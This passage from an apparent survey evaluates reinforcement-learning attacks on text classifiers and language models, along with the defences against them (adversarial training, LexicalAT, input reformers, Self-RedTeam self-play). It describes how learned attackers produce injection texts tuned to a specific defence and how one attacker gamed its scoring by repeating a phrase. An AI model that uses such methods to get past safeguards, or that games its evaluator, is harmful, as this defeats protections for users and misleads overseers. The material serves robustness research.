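Attacks on language models also need many queries, although papers report the number less carefully. Five attempts in each of 32 sessions come to 160 queries per task, and more if training returns to the same task, but Nasr and colleagues don't give a total. They set no limit because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how efficiently. They note that GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short piece of text. Adapting XARELLO to a fact-checking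 classifier takes a similar number, at least 320,000, but XARELLO can then attack many texts.

Attackers also still exploit errors in the reward, but these errors are now in how the victim's output is judged. In the StruQ test, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the victim likely to echo it and earned a high score without revealing much about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand. For their main results, Perez and colleagues used the same classifier to train the attacker and to count its successes, so some of the 40% may be replies that the classifier wrongly labelled offensive.

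Findings about similarity and preserved labels mostly don't apply to attacks that write prompts from scratch. These prompts have no original whose meaning they must preserve, and ranking important words is of little use when there is no text to edit. Human judges are still needed, but they now judge whether the victim's reply is really harmful, or whether the agent really did what the attacker wanted.

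A reusable policy may also have less of an advantage over a fixed text. With language models, the attacker often doesn't care how the prompt looks, and an injection may reach the agent before any person reads it. Against Data Sentinel, training ended with one precise text that exploited details of the defence. An attacker can reuse such a text without the policy that produced it, at least until the developer changes the defence.

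## Do the generated examples make the attacked model more robust?

Researchers often justify these attacks as useful for defence. Vijayaraghavan and Roy expect adversarial examples to reveal a model's weak points so that adversarial training can counter them. Sabir and colleagues also consider such examples useful for improving robustness.

In its simplest form, adversarial training works like this:

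1. Train a classifier on ordinary labelled texts.
2. Attack the classifier on those same texts and keep the altered versions that fool it.
3. Give each altered text the label of its original.
4. Train the classifier again on the original and altered texts together.

If "Drinking orange juice provokes DEATH!" fooled the classifier, the sentence goes into the training data marked as misleading.

Step 3 assumes that the altered text kept its true label. If XARELLO's change from "injustice" to "work" removed the propaganda from the sentence, retraining on the altered sentence would teach the classifier to flag neutral language, which could cause false alarms on ordinary texts.

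Ideally, the classifier would train on the worst possible alteration of every text:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} -\log p_\phi(y \mid x')\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $N(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$. An attacker can only approximate the inner maximum, and a different alteration may become the worst one once retraining changes $\phi$.

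A convincing test therefore needs new attacks on the retrained classifier, because good results on the old examples may only show that it has memorised them. An attacker that learns from its victim should be trained again on the retrained classifier. The test also has to measure accuracy on ordinary texts, since a classifier that labelled everything misleading would let no misinformation through but would mislabel every accurate text.

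### Retraining on a fixed set of examples

Zang and colleagues attacked film-review sentences from the SST-2 training set with either their learned attack or the swarm search. They added different amounts of the resulting examples to the training data and retrained ALBERT. Then they attacked each retrained model with both methods, allowing up to 1,000 queries.

Training ALBERT on examples from the learned attack reduced attack success more than training it on examples from the swarm search, even when the swarm search was the attacker. The learned attack was also harder to defend against, whichever examples ALBERT trained on. Zang and colleagues don't explain why their examples helped more. Perhaps the learned attack succeeded on more of the training sentences, so its examples included harder cases.

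This experiment meets the requirement for a new attack and lets the attacker learn again, because the score-based version starts with new probabilities on every sentence. But Zang and colleagues report only how far attack success fell, so it's unclear whether ALBERT lost accuracy on ordinary sentences.

Fang and colleagues do report that accuracy. They retrained BERT classifiers on six datasets with examples from SDM-ATTACK and attacked them again with the same method. In the table, all figures are percentages. The last two columns multiply accuracy by the share of attacks that failed, assuming that the success rate covers only texts the classifier first got right:

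| Texts | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy under attack before | Accuracy under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 82.5 | 4 | 17 |
| IMDB reviews | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 79.2 | 8 | 19 |
| AG News items | 94.6 | 91.8 | 77.9 | 50.6 | 21 | 45 |
| Film-review sentences | 96.9 | 92.4 | 85.6 | 72.0 | 14 | 26 |
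| SNLI (entailment) | 89.1 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 13 | 19 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 84.5 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 18 | 32 |

Retraining made the model more robust on every dataset, and successful attacks had to change more words, for example 8.5% of an IMDB review instead of 4.1%. The attack still succeeded more than half the time on each dataset.

Fang and colleagues write that accuracy "is barely affected". That's true of Yelp, IMDB and SNLI, the three datasets in the main part of their paper. Accuracy on the other three, which appear only in an appendix, fell by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Wrong labels may explain some of the loss on MNLI, where human judges agreed with the original label on only 79% of the altered texts.

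Fang and colleagues don't say whether they trained the word finder again. Even with the old word finder, the attack would adapt somewhat, because SDM-ATTACK tries each synonym on the current victim and keeps the best one. A newly trained word finder might do more damage. They also tested the retrained classifiers only against SDM-ATTACK, so the results don't show whether retraining protects against other attacks.

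### Undoing the changes instead of retraining

In *Text Adversarial Examples Generation and Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) try to repair the text before it reaches the classifier, and leave the classifier unchanged. Their attack replaces spaces in IMDB reviews with hyphens, as in "good-but" or "see-Home". The victim is a small neural network that represents each review as the average of its word vectors. A hyphenated pair probably has no vector of its own, so the classifier loses both words.

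Li and colleagues call the victim's confidence in the correct label the reward, though the attacker tries to lower it. The attacker turns randomly chosen spaces into hyphens while it is making progress, and turns randomly chosen hyphens back into spaces when it isn't. The published algorithm has no policy or Q-function that improves with experience, so it is closer to random search than to the other attacks here.

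The defence has two parts. A detector, trained on 2,500 altered and 2,500 ordinary reviews, decides whether a review has been attacked. If so, a "reformer" replaces the hyphens with spaces before the classifier reads it. On 1,600 test reviews, the accuracies in percent were:

| Classifier | Ordinary reviews | Ordinary reviews, with defence | Altered reviews | Altered reviews, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
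| Small network used to make the examples | 84.0 | 85.7 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| LSTM | 86.5 | 86.1 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 67.7 | 68.0 | 48.3 | 57.7 |

For the small network, the defence recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Since the reformer reverses exactly the change that the attacker makes, most of the remaining errors probably come from altered reviews that the detector missed. Sending every review through the reformer would avoid those misses. Li and colleagues use a detector to avoid changing ordinary reviews, but they don't report how much the simpler defence would reduce accuracy.

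The attack was designed without the defence in place. An attacker who knew about the reformer could delete spaces instead of replacing them with hyphens, so the reformer would have no hyphens to remove.

### What happens when the attacker adapts again?

Przybyła and colleagues suggest adding XARELLO's examples to a classifier's training data, but they don't test this. In earlier work they cite, Li and colleagues test a defence, and *ANTI-Disinformation* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2023) combines attack and defence to make disinformation detection on social media more robust.

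Retraining might work well against the frozen network but much less well against one that adapts again. The frozen network would waste queries on replacements that no longer worked, such as "provokes" for "causes", just as it would if a spelling correction were added after adaptation. An attacker that adapted again would learn to prefer other replacements, perhaps "brings".

An attacker can make 110,400 versions of a 24-word propaganda sentence by replacing two words, if each word has 20 candidate replacements. A fixed training set might contain one altered version of each sentence, so the defence depends on how well the classifier generalises from that version to the rest.

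The number of generated examples matters too. Generating one from each of the 3,200 fact-checking practice texts would add less than 2% to that task's 172,763 training examples. For propaganda, generating one from each of the 2,920 practice texts would add 23% to the training set. The defender could generate more examples by attacking the classifier's own training texts.

A good experiment would attack the retrained classifier with the old frozen network, a newly adapted one and raw XARELLO. If the old network did badly but the new one did nearly as well as the old one had before retraining, the classifier would have learned to resist one network's attacks without becoming much more robust.

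Language models have the same problem, since training on known attacks didn't protect Circuit Breakers or StruQ from new attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

### Training the attacker and the classifier in turn

One response is to keep generating new examples as the classifier changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, did this for sentiment classifiers. Their attacker, a BiLSTM called the generator, chooses one of five actions for each word, using the WordNet dictionary:

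- Leave the word unchanged.
- Replace it with a more general word, such as "sandwich" for "hamburger".
- Replace it with a more specific word, such as "salmon" for "fish".
- Replace it with a synonym.
- Replace it with a "neighbour" that belongs to the same category, such as "donkey" for "elephant".

The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct label:

$$r = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

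A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 gives a reward of 0.41, while a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 gives 0.69. The generator is therefore still rewarded for making a text harder after the label has flipped. Xu and colleagues subtract the average reward as a baseline and update the generator with a policy gradient.

The classifier first trains on ordinary texts, and the generator then trains against it for three epochs. After that, they take turns. The generator alters a text and learns from the reward, then the classifier trains on the altered text with its original label. The classifier also trains on the unaltered text afterward so that it retains what it learned earlier.

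Xu and colleagues tested this on a recurrent network (RNN), a convolutional network (CNN) and BERT. To measure robustness, they altered the test sentences with two generators, one trained with the RNN and one with the CNN. The accuracies on SST-2, in percent, were:

| Test sentences | Ordinary RNN | RNN trained with LexicalAT | Ordinary CNN | CNN trained with LexicalAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
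| Altered by the RNN's generator | 69.9 | 76.4 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Altered by the CNN's generator | 68.8 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 76.3 |

The training restored more than half of the lost accuracy. It also helped each classifier against the generator trained with the other classifier.

However, these are fixed sets of altered sentences, and the generators are apparently the same ones used in the training. Xu and colleagues didn't train a new generator against the finished classifier or test it with an outside search such as TextFooler. The attack is also fairly mild, since each generator makes only one attempt per sentence.

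### Did LexicalAT also improve ordinary accuracy?

Xu and colleagues emphasise the gains on unaltered texts, which are small. BERT improved by 0.11 to 0.74 points on four datasets. The smallest gain, on film-review sentences, amounts to about one more sentence classified correctly out of 1,089.

The gains for the smaller networks also depend on which kinds of replacement the generator may use. When all were allowed, the CNN scored 80.18% on SST-2 and 74.84% on the other set of film-review sentences, below the ordinary CNN's 80.62% and 75.85%. The improvements in the main results come from versions that leave out one kind of replacement, and which one works best to leave out varies between datasets. If Xu and colleagues made that choice by looking at the test results, the reported gains are too high.

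LexicalAT attributes its gains to the learned policy because random synonym replacement, an older way to add training data, brought almost no improvement. But the figures for random replacement come from another team's experiments, and LexicalAT's replacements aren't limited to synonyms. A generator that picks randomly from LexicalAT's own replacements would be a better comparison.

One of their experiments bears directly on whether an attacker learns its victim's particular weaknesses, which the XARELLO experiments leave open. Xu and colleagues trained each network on examples made for itself and on examples made for the other:

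| Extra training examples | RNN accuracy on SST-2 (%) | CNN accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.81 | 80.62 |
| Made for the RNN | 81.44 | 80.89 |
| Made for the CNN | 81.22 | 81.27 |

Each network gained most from its own examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that models share some weaknesses and have others of their own. This is plausible, but the advantages are only 0.22 and 0.38 points, or about four and seven sentences out of 1,821. They are also differences in ordinary accuracy, which measures weaknesses only indirectly.

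### Self-play between attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to chatbots in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They argue that when developers attack a fixed model and patch it afterwards, attackers overfit to obsolete weaknesses and defenders always lag behind new attacks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model writes adversarial prompts and then answers them, and a separate reward model scores the result. The model keeps learning in both roles, so the attacks change along with the defence.

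Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every adversarial prompt safely. The defender can always stay safe by refusing, so the attacker can't expect to win anything at equilibrium. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could gain by switching to it, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

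The proof doesn't show that training reaches this point, and nobody can check every possible prompt to find out. In experiments with five models from the Llama and Qwen families, the attacks were 17.80% more diverse, measured by comparing sentence vectors. Across 14 benchmarks, the largest safety improvement in models already trained on human feedback was 95%.

A chatbot that refused everything would also be safe, so tests of this method need to include ordinary requests, just as tests of a retrained classifier need to include ordinary texts. The guarantee also depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as safe, the attacker gets no reward for provoking that reply, and training does not steer the defender away from it.
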